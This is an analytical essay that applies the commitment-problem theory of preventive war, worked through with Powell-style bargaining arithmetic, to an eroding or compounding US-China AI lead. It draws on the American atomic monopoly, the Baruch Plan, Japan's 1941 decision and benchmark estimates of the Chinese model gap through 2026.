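# Whether an AI Lead Shrinks or Grows, and Which Side Then Cannot Trust the Other's Promises

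## How a shift in power makes promises hard to trust

A commitment problem arises when two rivals both prefer a deal to a conflict, but the deal fails because one of them will later have the power and the incentive to break it. Political scientists developed the idea to explain wars between states whose relative strength is changing. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because the United States and China are competing over a technology that could change how strong each is, and nobody knows whether a lead will shrink or grow.

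The leader is the side ahead in AI, and the laggard is the side behind. The rising side is the one whose relative power is growing, and the declining side is the one whose relative power is shrinking. A leader can be rising or declining. An eroding lead shrinks as the laggard catches up, for instance by buying more compute (the chips and computing time used to train and run AI) or by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to acquire some of its ability cheaply. A compounding lead widens because being ahead helps the leader advance faster. That could happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The milestones in that process are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence, which far exceeds them. The most extreme lead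 is a decisive strategic advantage, which is large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals and keep that position.

In the usual account of shifting power, a declining leader faces a rising challenger, and an eroding AI lead fits that account. If the lead compounds instead, it is the leader's promises that are hard to trust, and the laggard has a reason to act early. How far the theory supports this reversal depends on its details, including some of its arithmetic.

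### Why war is a puzzle

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, started from the fact that wars destroy things both sides value. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1, the weaker state would win a war over it with probability 0.3, and fighting would destroy a tenth of it. The weaker state can expect 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 from war, and the stronger state 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Any peaceful division that gives the weaker state between 0.27 and 0.37 leaves both better off than fighting. Such bargains exist whatever the odds of winning, as long as fighting destroys something both sides value. Fearon objected that most explanations of war show why fighting might look attractive but do not explain why the two states could not settle on one of these bargains.

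He thought two explanations passed the test. Leaders may know things about their own strength or resolve that the other side does not, and have reasons to bluff about them, so bargaining fails. Or they may see a good bargain but be unable to trust each other to keep it. He also allowed, without much conviction, that some prizes cannot be divided. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), rejected this third explanation, arguing that two states could always award an indivisible prize by a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid the destruction. The obstacle is that the loser of the lottery may refuse to hand over the prize, which is again a commitment problem.

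Powell also argued that bluffing and misjudgement cannot explain every war, and that some wars must have a cause that remains even when both sides are fully informed. In the standard models based on bluffing and misjudgement, a state that knows exactly what its adversary wants will always concede it, however much it is, because conceding is better for the state than fighting. He found this a bizarre reading of 1939, since Britain became less willing to accommodate Hitler as it grew more certain of his aims after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia. Long civil wars raise a similar difficulty, because after a few years of fighting each side usually has a fair idea of what the other can do.

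### The rising side's promise

A shift in power can be such a cause. A preventive attack uses force or sabotage now to stop an expected loss of relative power later. Jack Levy's *Preventive War* distinguishes it from preemption, in which a state expects an imminent attack and wants the advantage of moving first. A state acting preventively may be in no immediate danger.

Older accounts of preventive war assumed that a declining state strikes because it expects its rival to attack once the rival is stronger. Fearon asked why the two could not make a deal instead. The rising side does not want a war while it is still weak, so it has good reason to offer concessions, some now and some later. It can deliver the immediate concessions, but no authority above states can make it deliver the later ones. Once it is more likely to win a war, it can renegotiate for better terms. The declining side foresees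 this, and if the concessions available now are too small to make up for the worse terms later, it does better to fight while its odds are good.

In Fearon's phrase, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept". He illustrated the point with the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have gained a great deal of bargaining power over the United States, which relied on oil, without invading it. The argument holds even if neither side is greedy or misreads the other, and both agree about who is stronger, who will be stronger, and what each wants. The rising side's goodwill helps little, because the temptation to break its promises comes from its new position.

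Before the First World War, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Austria-Hungary feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans on behalf of the Slavs there. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint in return for being left alone, but Fearon judged that promise so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He did not claim that fear of a stronger Russia caused the war by itself. In July 1914 German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, and that fear mostly made them more willing to risk a Russian refusal.

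Writers often say that a state "faces" a commitment problem, which can mean two different things. The rising side wants to secure its safety with a promise that others don't trust, while the declining side would accept a reliable promise but cannot get one, and so may strike. The distinction is important when the AI leader might be either the rising or the declining side.

Fearon pointed out that the declining side also has a credibility problem. If it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, the rising side would gain no leverage from its growth, and the declining side would have no need to fight early. But both sides know that when the time comes, the declining side would prefer the worse terms to a war at bad odds.

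### Powell's condition

In Powell's general form of the argument, two sides divide benefits worth 1 in every round, forever. Each side values a benefit in the next round at δ times the same benefit now, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and a value near 1 means patience. The whole stream of benefits is then worth B = 1/(1 − δ) today. In any round, either side can stop bargaining and use force, which secures it an expected share of the stream but destroys some of the total. Let M1(t) and M2(t) be the amounts that the rising and declining sides, respectively, can expect to secure by using force in round t.

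To keep the peace, the rising side must provide the declining side with at least M2(t). It can hand over the entire benefit of the current round, which is 1. It can also promise part of what comes afterwards, up to a limit. Next round it will be able to secure M1(t+1) by force, so nobody will believe a promise that leaves it with less than that. The most it can credibly promise out of the future is δ[B − M1(t+1)]. The declining side therefore fights if

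M2(t) > 1 + δ[B − M1(t+1)].

Because 1 + δB is the same as B, subtracting M1(t) from both sides and rearranging gives

δM1(t+1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)].

The left-hand side of the inequality measures how much the rising side's power grows from one round to the next. The right-hand side is what peace saves, which is the whole stream minus what the two sides could secure by fighting over it. War follows when the shift in one round exceeds what peace saves. The condition does not depend on whether M1 starts out larger or smaller than M2.

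Preemption is a special case of a shift in power. A state that bargains when it could have attacked gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power to the rival. If war destroys a tenth of the benefits and both sides are patient, Powell's formula implies that bargaining breaks down when a side's chance of winning is more than about 11 percentage points higher if it strikes first than if its rival does.

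### The two-round case

The simplest example of a preventive war has one shift in power. The rising side's chance of winning is p in the first round and p + D from the second round onwards, and war destroys a share d of the stream of benefits.

If the declining side fights at once, it can expect (1 − p)(1 − d) per round. If it waits, it receives at most 1 in the first round. After that, it must leave the rising side as much as that side could win by war, which is (p + D)(1 − d), and it keeps 1 − (p + D)(1 − d). In every later round, the declining side therefore gets D(1 − d) − d less than if it had fought at once. D(1 − d) is the share it gives up because the odds have shifted, and d is the destruction it avoids.

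Very patient states care almost entirely about the later rounds. They fight whenever

D(1 − d) > d.

If war destroys a tenth of the benefits, any shift above about 0.11 is enough. If it destroys three tenths, the shift must exceed about 0.43. If it destroys half or more, no shift is enough, because the threshold is at least 1 and a probability cannot rise by more than 1.

Less patient states also give weight to the payment in the first round. By waiting, the declining side can gain up to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d) in that round, compared with what war would have brought it. It fights only if the later losses, discounted to the present, outweigh this gain. Solving for the shift gives a threshold of

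D = d/[δ(1 − d)] + p(1 − δ)/δ.

As δ approaches 1, the second term goes to zero and the threshold approaches d/(1 − d), as before. When δ is lower, p stays in the formula, so the starting odds also affect the threshold.

### Does the leader have to be the one in decline?

Most writing on shifts in power assumes that the dominant state is declining relative to a challenger. Power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski set out in *World Politics* and developed with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980), predicts great wars when a dissatisfied challenger draws level with the dominant state. Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) focuses more on the dominant state, which may be tempted to weaken the challenger while it still can. Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argues that dominant powers' fear of decline is the main cause of major wars. These accounts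 all share the assumption of decline but disagree about who starts the fighting. Schweller's *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) gives the prescription that realists usually draw from it, which is that a declining dominant power should strike the rising challenger as a matter of prudence.

The usual example of a declining state is the most powerful one, but other states can decline too. Levy noted in a footnote to *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) that any state declining relative to a particular adversary can act preventively, though leading states may do so more often. He also noted that decline is relative, so a state whose capabilities are growing may still have a motive for preventive war if its adversary's are growing faster. A state that trails in AI is in this position if it improves every year but the leader improves faster. Kim and Morrow,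 in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), disputed the special importance given to the point where the rising state overtakes the declining one. They argued that a predictable shift should have the same effect on demands for change whether it brings the rising state to 70%, 100% or 130% of the declining state's capabilities. Fearon extended his own reasoning to AGI in a 2025 paper on AGI and nuclear weapons.

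In the two-round case, suppose either that a challenger's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.5 or that a leader's chance rises from 0.7 to 0.9. Both shifts are 0.2, and war destroys a tenth of the benefits. Very patient states fight in both cases because 0.2 exceeds 0.11. At a discount factor of 0.9, the two cases have different outcomes.

| | Challenger rises from 0.3 to 0.5 | Leader rises from 0.7 to 0.9 |
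|---|---|---|
| Declining side | Leader | Laggard |
| What it gets per round by fighting at once | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| What it gets per round in peace, after the shift | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Present value of its later losses from waiting | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Most it can gain in the first round by waiting | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Shift above which it fights | 0.157 | 0.201 |
| Result of a shift of 0.2 | War | Peace, just |

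A declining laggard is easier to buy off than a declining leader because it would gain less by war. Each loses 0.08 per round after the shift, a loss worth 0.72 today. In the first round, the rising side can hand over at most the whole benefit of that round. A declining leader would have taken 0.63 of it by war anyway, so the payment adds at most 0.37, which is less than the loss. A declining laggard would have taken only 0.27, so the same payment adds up to 0.73, just enough to cover the loss.

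The margin between 0.73 and 0.72 depends on the numbers chosen. At a discount factor of 0.91, the declining laggard also fights, and below about 0.82 neither side does. The general result is that a declining laggard will put up with at least as much as a declining leader facing a shift of the same size.

The table also assumes, as Powell does, that the declining side makes the offers. This favours peace, because that side keeps whatever peace saves even after its rival has grown. In Fearon's version the rising side sets the terms, and once it is stronger it offers only terms that the other side barely prefers to war. Under that assumption, the thresholds in the example drop to about 0.046 for the declining leader and 0.090 for the declining laggard, so a shift of 0.2 brings war whichever side is declining. If the states are very patient, any shift at all does. Powell's condition therefore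 identifies the cases in which no believable promise could keep the peace. Below his threshold a deal is possible, but it still depends on the stronger party taking less than it could.

This argument treats power as a single number, the chance of winning a war. A lead in AI matters here only as far as it changes that chance, and the side ahead in AI may not be the side more likely to win. Levy doubts that one dimension is enough even for the historical cases. In the mid-1930s, France worried most about the German army and Britain about the German air force. He has also described rivals who each believed they were declining, either because one of them misread the trend or because they measured power differently. Prussia and France before 1870 may be an example.

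### Ceiling, cost and speed

A leader has less room to rise than a challenger. If its chance of winning is already 0.95, it can gain at most 0.05, short of the 0.11 that the example requires. When war destroys a tenth of the benefits, no leader whose chance exceeds about 0.89 can grow enough to meet Powell's condition. If the leader's chance is 0.95, the laggard has a 5% chance of winning the benefits that survive a war, which is worth 0.045 per round. Even against a leader certain of victory, the laggard could hold out for up to 0.1 in peace, because the leader would rather concede that much than fight.

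This ceiling depends on the laggard actually receiving that 0.1. If the leader dictates the terms, the laggard can expect nothing from peace once its defeat is certain, so a very patient laggard would rather fight while it still has a 5% chance of winning. A laggard with a discount factor of 0.9 would still take the first-round payment and stay at peace.

More destructive fighting, by contrast, increases the size of the shift that both sides can tolerate. A form of attack that destroyed only 2% of the benefits would lower the threshold for patient states to about 0.02. That result may not apply to sabotage that does little damage, because war in these models settles the contest for good, while a limited strike may only postpone it. Levy makes the same point about strikes on weapons programmes. If the target can rebuild within a few years, the respite may be too short to justify the risk.

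A round in the model is the time the rising side has to make concessions before it becomes stronger, so the faster the shift, the less it can concede. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 per year. If the leader takes a year to climb from 0.7 to 0.9, the declining laggard just keeps the peace, because the shift of 0.2 is slightly below its threshold of 0.201. If the climb takes a month, the discount factor per round is about 0.991, the laggard's threshold falls to about 0.118, and it fights. The declining leader's threshold falls to about 0.115, almost the same as the laggard's, so the laggard's weakness no longer does much to keep the peace.

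Levy adds some reasons outside the formula. A rapid shift leaves the declining state little time to rearm, find allies or reach an accommodation. When leaders cannot tell how powerful a rival will become, they may also treat the speed of its rise as a sign of how far it will go. Whether they expect the shift to last also matters. British leaders in the mid-1930s thought Germany's gains in relative power would be temporary, and Levy considers this the critical reason they chose appeasement.

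Krainin (2015) derived a condition under which even a gradual shift in power can cause a preventive war if it persists, possibly after some delay. Suppose the example runs longer, and the challenger's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.5 over ten rounds, by 0.02 each time. Each step is well below the threshold of 0.11. But at a discount factor of 0.99, the leader could get 63 units by fighting at the start and at most about 59 from any believable series of payments in peace. If the leader's chance instead rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the declining laggard could get 27 units by fighting and at most about 26.7 in peace, so peace narrowly fails there too. The declining side may first collect payments for a while, then fight partway through the shift. At a discount factor of 0.9, neither shift causes war, because the worst terms are too far in the future to matter much.

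### Where the shift comes from

In the two-round case, power changes without anyone choosing it, as it might through economic growth, but some of the most dangerous shifts are chosen. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, an account of work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, contrasts the economic rise of Japan and West Germany in the 1980s with a decision by Iran to build nuclear weapons. The growth was gradual, neither country turned it into a powerful military, and the United States never treated either as a security threat. An Iranian bomb would transform relations with the United States even if Iran's economy were shrinking. A state that can choose such a shift can, in principle, choose to forgo it, so the two sides can bargain over the shift itself as well as over how to divide the spoils.

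Fearon thought the two sides might avoid this problem if they could transfer or limit the sources of power. The rising side may then have reason to hold back its own growth, since doing so could spare it an attack. He interpreted the old European practice of "compensation" this way, since a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too.

Bargaining is also dangerous when the thing conceded is itself a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded a few small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they believed he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. In later work, which Powell reviews, Fearon found that such concessions need not end in war if each one changes the odds of winning only a little. The stronger side then gains a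 little at a time, and the weaker side never quite prefers to fight. War requires a concession that causes a large jump in the odds. When fighting destroys a fixed share d of the benefits, Powell put the jump needed to guarantee war at d/(1 − d) or more, which is also the threshold for patient states in the two-round case.

He described one other route to war, which requires no shift in power. Most of these models treat deterrence as free, but arming year after year is expensive. A state that could deter its rival indefinitely may still prefer to fight if a war now would cost less than continuing to arm.

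The historical record supports the theory, but only loosely. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Schweller stresses that shifts in power have only sometimes led to war, and claims that no democracy has ever started a preventive war, a claim Levy considers too strong. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century without going to war. Levy cannot name a war for which the preventive motive was sufficient on its own. He also observes that weak states seldom attack stronger rivals that are pulling further ahead, though Japan in 1941 is an important exception.

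*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* describes a difficulty in testing the theory statistically. The theory concerns how leaders expect the balance of power to change, but the usual data record only what the balance was. Counts of soldiers, ships and steel also miss the abrupt changes that Levy thinks matter a great deal, such as a technological breakthrough or the completion of a strategic railway. Two rivals whose measured strength stayed steady may have been close to war because one of them expected a breakthrough that never came.

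## Two precedents: the American atomic monopoly and Japan in 1941

For two cases, the archives show what leaders expected as well as what forces they had. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and American officials knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build its own. In 1941 Japan had a navy that could take on the American fleet in the Pacific, and Japanese officials knew that American shipbuilding would soon leave Japan far behind. In the two-round example, a declining laggard was slightly easier to keep at peace than a declining leader. The opposite happened in these cases, since the United States, the declining leader, never attacked the Soviet Union, while Japan, the declining laggard, attacked the United States.

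### A monopoly that nobody expected to last

In September 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the scientific side of the American project, predicted that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, traces the later American proposals for international control to Bush and Conant's thinking. In March 1946 a State Department panel gave a less definite estimate, writing in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that the monopoly could not be permanent and that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years.

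Intelligence analysts at what became the CIA regularly estimated when the first Soviet bomb would appear. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) compares their estimates with what happened. The table lists the estimates alongside the official size of the American stockpile, which the Department of Energy (1993) kept secret until the Cold War was over.

| Year | American bombs | American estimate of the first Soviet bomb |
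|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | |
| 1946 | 9 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1947 | 13 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| 1948 | 50 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 1949 | 170 | The same, in a report of 24 August |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of those reports.

The analysts had reasoned mainly from geology. As far as they knew, the Soviet Union had no rich uranium ore, and the United States and Britain had taken control of the main sources elsewhere. But they also had evidence that a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, was sending east 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which is used to make uranium metal. The United States produced three to five tons of calcium a year in total. The shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and in June 1947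 the analysts acknowledged that this suggested two large reactors. Still, they trusted their ore figures, concluded that the Soviet Union could not feed reactors of that size, and judged that the programme was going badly.

The error probably made restraint easier, because a government that expects four more years of monopoly has little reason to start a war this year. The United States learned that the estimate was wrong only after the monopoly had ended.

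The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, compiled by the NRDC, an American environmental group, gives higher stockpile counts than the official series, such as 32 for 1947 and 110 for 1948. The usable arsenal was smaller than either count suggests. In the spring of 1947 the United States had parts for perhaps seven bombs and had assembled none of them. Both series climb steeply, though, and by the official one the arsenal grew thirteenfold in the last two years of the monopoly.

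The American lead in number of bombs was growing when the monopoly ended in 1949. A year after the Soviet test, the United States had 299 bombs and the Soviet Union had very few. But the United States had lost the assurance that nobody could answer an atomic attack in kind. Whether the leader was rising or declining depended on whether the number of bombs or that assurance mattered more, and American officials worried about losing the assurance.

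### The case for striking first

Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy an unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. According to the historian Gentile, the idea of preventive war became widespread and influenced postwar military planning. Leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a strong American ideal, so more of them may have favoured it than the written record shows.

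The best-known public appeal for preventive war came in August 1950, a year after the Soviet test, when Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The administration disowned the speech, and a week later President Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. The American monopoly had ended, but the Soviet arsenal was still tiny, so people still argued for attacking before it grew.

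The government's reasons for refusing were partly military. In May 1949 a committee reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Holloway notes that the Joint Chiefs built this judgement into their emergency war plan. NSC-68, the strategy paper that officials drafted for Truman in early 1950, similarly concluded that a surprise attack would probably not make Moscow surrender and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It added that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant.

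On those estimates, the United States could have secured little by fighting, so Powell's condition for war would not hold even though a large shift in power was coming. The theory can therefore explain the restraint, but so can the moral objection. CIA analysts also advised that Soviet moves, however menacing, were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West, which gave a further reason for calm.

These explanations are hard to separate because they all predict the same outcome. By 1952 the United States had 841 bombs and still did not attack, which suggests that a shortage of bombs was not the whole explanation. But by then the Soviet Union could retaliate, so attacking had also become more dangerous. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues more broadly that neither the leading theories nor the histories fully explain American choices about nuclear weapons.

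### Who would disarm first

The United States also offered to give up its monopoly by agreement. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to represent the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) put the steps in a definite order:

1. The countries would agree on a charter, which would fix the stages of the transition.
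2. The authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control, with inspectors free to enter every country.
3. It would take over the plants that made material for bombs, and the countries would set penalties for violations. No member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator.
4. Once all this was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had, and hand over the rest of its know-how.

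Some information would be shared earlier, as each stage required it. The penalties were largely Baruch's addition. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that automatic punishment went much further than the State Department panel had recommended.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a plan that reversed the order. The United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) would have banned atomic weapons first and required every country to destroy its stocks within three months of ratification, when only the United States had any. A newspaper report from that July, *Soviet's Proposal*, describes Gromyko asking why countries should stockpile atomic weapons if they all agreed to use atomic energy only for good. Under the plan, each state would punish violators on its own territory, and the Soviet Union would keep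 its veto.

Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up control of its uranium while the United States kept its bombs and went on making more. If the Americans then found the controls inadequate, they could have put off giving up their bombs indefinitely, and nobody could have forced them to do it. A uranium survey would also have revealed targets for American bombers. In a report that anyone in Moscow could read, the State Department panel had assured Americans that they would still have the advantage in atomic weapons if the plan collapsed partway through.

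Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. American troops were going home while Soviet troops stayed in Europe. According to OSTI's *International Control*, an Energy Department history, this is why the United States would not give up its atomic deterrent without adequate controls.

Sharing knowledge carried a different risk, because nobody can take back a secret once it is out. The State Department panel pointed out that plants and stockpiles, by contrast, would move slowly, and that many would stay on American soil throughout the transition. The panel could not say how much time disclosing a secret would save a rival. It might be a year or so, or no significant time.

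The United States could have taken a smaller first step by keeping the few bombs it had but making no more while the talks went on. American officials commissioned a secret analysis of the idea, which *Weekly Document 14 Tolman on the Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture 1946* (2012) reproduces. Richard Tolman, a physicist advising Baruch's delegation, recommended against it in October 1946. One of his reasons was that if the United States made a show of stopping and later resumed, the reversal would damage international relations. That risk would have made even this modest concession more convincing to Moscow and less attractive to Washington.

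On 31 December 1946 the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union abstained, and later opposed the plan in the Security Council. By early 1947 the plan had no realistic chance of being adopted.

The Soviet Union may not have wanted a deal at all, although this looks like a commitment problem on both sides. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. The Soviet Union continued its crash programme to build a bomb throughout. The United States was not threatening an attack that the Soviet Union might have averted by holding back. If the Soviet Union waited a few years, it would have its own bomb without accepting inspectors.

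### A laggard that did not wait

Japan's situation in 1941 was the reverse, because every year of peace would leave it weaker relative to the United States. American industry was about ten times the size of Japan's. In July 1940 Congress passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which provided for 70% more naval tonnage. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) lists the new ships as 18 aircraft carriers, 6 battleships, 33 cruisers, 115 destroyers and 43 submarines.

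In late 1941 the Japanese navy had 70% of the tonnage of the American navy. Japanese planners projected that the ratio would fall to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. Leaving out losses, this was correct given the building programmes of the time. Japan's share of the two navies' combined tonnage would drop from 41% to 23%. The army chief of staff, Hajime Sugiyama, warned that the gap in air power would widen even faster.

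Japan was the weaker country overall, but it had a temporary naval advantage in the Pacific, where it planned to fight. Much of the American navy was in the Atlantic, and in the Pacific Japan had ten aircraft carriers to America's three and ten battleships to America's eight. This made an attack less reckless than it seems from the industrial figures.

Oil made Japan's decision to attack urgent by December 1941. The naval projections do not explain the timing, because Japan's share of the combined tonnage was projected to fall by only two percentage points in 1942, then by six in 1943 and ten in 1944. On tonnage alone, Japan could have waited another year with little loss of relative strength.

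Japan imported 90% of its oil, and at least three quarters of those imports came from the United States. On 26 July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. Record argues that Roosevelt meant to keep some oil flowing and to use the threat of a complete cut-off as leverage. Officials who wanted to go further, including Dean Acheson, refused every application to buy oil. Roosevelt learned of this in August and did not reverse it. Japan had enough oil in reserve for 18 to 24 months of normal use, but war would use it up sooner.

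According to the army historian Morton in *Japan's Decision for War*, Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, then told the Emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war and that he doubted it could win a sweeping victory in that time. He advised leaving the alliance with Germany and coming to terms with the United States. The head of the government's Planning Board thought the blockade would cause Japan to collapse within two years. On 6 September, a conference held in the Emperor's presence decided to keep negotiating but to prepare for war if there was no prospect of a settlement by early October.

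By then Nagano was arguing for war. He told an imperial conference that month that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted, and so it should fight. The premier, Fumimaro Konoye, wanted to agree to withdraw troops from China. The war minister, Hideki Tojo, refused, and in mid-October Konoye resigned and Tojo replaced him. On 30 November Konoye asked why Japan could not go on "with broken economic relations but without war". Tojo answered that this would end in "gradual impoverishment".

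Both services thought that delay would be disastrous. They calculated that by March 1942, American naval superiority and reinforcements in the Philippines would make their plan extremely hazardous, if not impossible. They also wanted to finish conquering Malaya by spring, when the Soviet Union might attack in Manchuria.

Few of these men expected to win a long war. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had told Konoye in 1940 that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would follow. Japan planned to seize the oil and other resources of Southeast Asia, fortify a ring of islands around them, and make the fighting so costly that the United States would settle; no one in Tokyo proposed to invade it.

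### Why Tokyo could not trust a settlement

The United States offered, in effect, to resume trade if Japan left China and Indochina. Record thinks the Japanese had good reason to fear further demands, because they would still depend on American oil and nothing would stop Washington from demanding Manchuria, Korea and Formosa next. Yoshimichi Hara, who spoke for the Emperor at the conferences, said shortly before the attack that giving in would cost Japan its gains from the wars of 1894 and 1904 as well as Manchuria. The United States had not demanded all of that, and Hara was including what he expected Japan to lose later.

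American leaders saw a truce as a way to gain time. In November the army and navy wanted a temporary agreement, and General Leonard Gerow, the army's chief planner, argued that even a short peace would let the United States complete its defences in the Philippines. Roosevelt's advisers drafted an agreement, but he dropped it on 26 November, partly because Secretary of State Cordell Hull doubted that Japan would accept it and feared its effect on Chinese morale. Gerow's argument is an example of a rising side wanting peace while it is still weak, and it shows why a declining side might refuse a truce.

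A leader can placate a declining laggard with concessions only if it is willing to make them. In its last proposal, on 20 November, Japan asked for oil and an end to American interference in China, in return for an immediate withdrawal from southern Indochina. Hull considered those terms "virtually a surrender".

### Resources, pride and misjudgement

Record accepts that the embargo drove Japan "into the logic of preventive war", but concludes that Japanese pride and the threat of economic ruin dictated the decision for war. Japan's leaders wanted to dominate East Asia and could not accept permanent dependence on the United States. Japan could probably have regained its oil supply by leaving China. The theory takes each side's aims as given, but Japan's aims explain much of why no peaceful option seemed bearable.

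Misjudgement also played a large part. Many Japanese officers thought Americans were too soft and divided for a long war. The army had not seriously assessed the United States as an enemy, and saw no need to unless the navy said outright that the war was unwinnable. Both services expected Germany to dominate Europe.

Morton thinks Japan's biggest mistake may have been to attack the United States at all. Japan wanted British and Dutch territory, and in a February 1941 poll only 39% of Americans supported risking war to protect Singapore and the Dutch East Indies. Japan assumed the United States would fight anyway, so it struck first. If that assumption was wrong, the preventive war was unnecessary even by Japan's own reasoning.

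Other evidence suggests that error doesn't fully explain Japan's decision. Record quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan, who found "a prolonged, agonizing debate between two repugnant alternatives" where others had seen a rush to suicide. Morton believes Japan's leaders would probably have made the same choice even if they had fully understood the risks.

The timing fits a theory of shifting power well, but the decline that mattered most was sudden, and the United States had imposed it. Japan had known about the American naval programme for more than a year without attacking, then attacked within months of losing its oil. The case is better evidence that a laggard will fight when a stronger rival cuts off its supplies than that it will fight simply because the rival is growing faster.

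### Ships, bombs and AI

Japanese planners could project the naval ratio three years ahead because warships take years to build and Congress had published the programme. An atomic programme was easier to hide, but it still needed uranium, large plants and time. The authority Baruch proposed would have started with uranium because no country could build a bomb without it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) draws lessons for AI from the Baruch Plan, but AI has no comparably simple material to control. Chips come closest, but better algorithms can make the same chips more productive without any visible change.

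There is also no agreed unit for measuring a lead in AI. A laggard would have to guess how far behind it was and how fast the gap was changing. If AI speeds up AI research, past growth may be a poor guide to the next two years. The American analysts of the 1940s had an easier problem and were still wrong by almost four years. Their mistake made the leader feel safer than it was. A laggard that made the opposite mistake, and thought its rival was about to pull away for good, might attack to prevent a shift that would not have happened.

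## The gap between American and Chinese AI models since 2023

An AI lead can mean any of three things. A lag in months is how long ago the leader's best model was only as good as the laggard's best model is now. A difference in ability is how much better the leader's model performs today, for instance how many more tasks it completes. A difference in power is how much more the leader's economy can produce, or how much better its armed forces would do in a war. The theory of commitment problems is about power, but almost all the measurements are of months or ability.

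The American lead over China, measured in months, is the best evidence that AI leads erode. Chinese developers were more than a year behind in early 2024, and most estimates since have put them three to nine months behind. Estimates of the gap in ability vary much more, and some have grown.

### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmark tests into a single index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch measured the Chinese lag for each day by finding the last time the best American model had scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average. The lag reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4, and it never fell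 below four months.

Epoch AI later found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four months behind the best closed models. This lag is a reasonable estimate of the gap between the two countries because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models itself and scores them with a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model completes the task is

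1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from test results, and reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. In the spring of 2026, CAISI (2026) gave 800 points to DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, and 1,260 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of completing a given task. On a task where GPT-5.5 would succeed half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

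The next leading Chinese model was closer to the American ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, from June 2026, performed as well as an American model from December 2025 and matched one from February 2026 in hacking ability.

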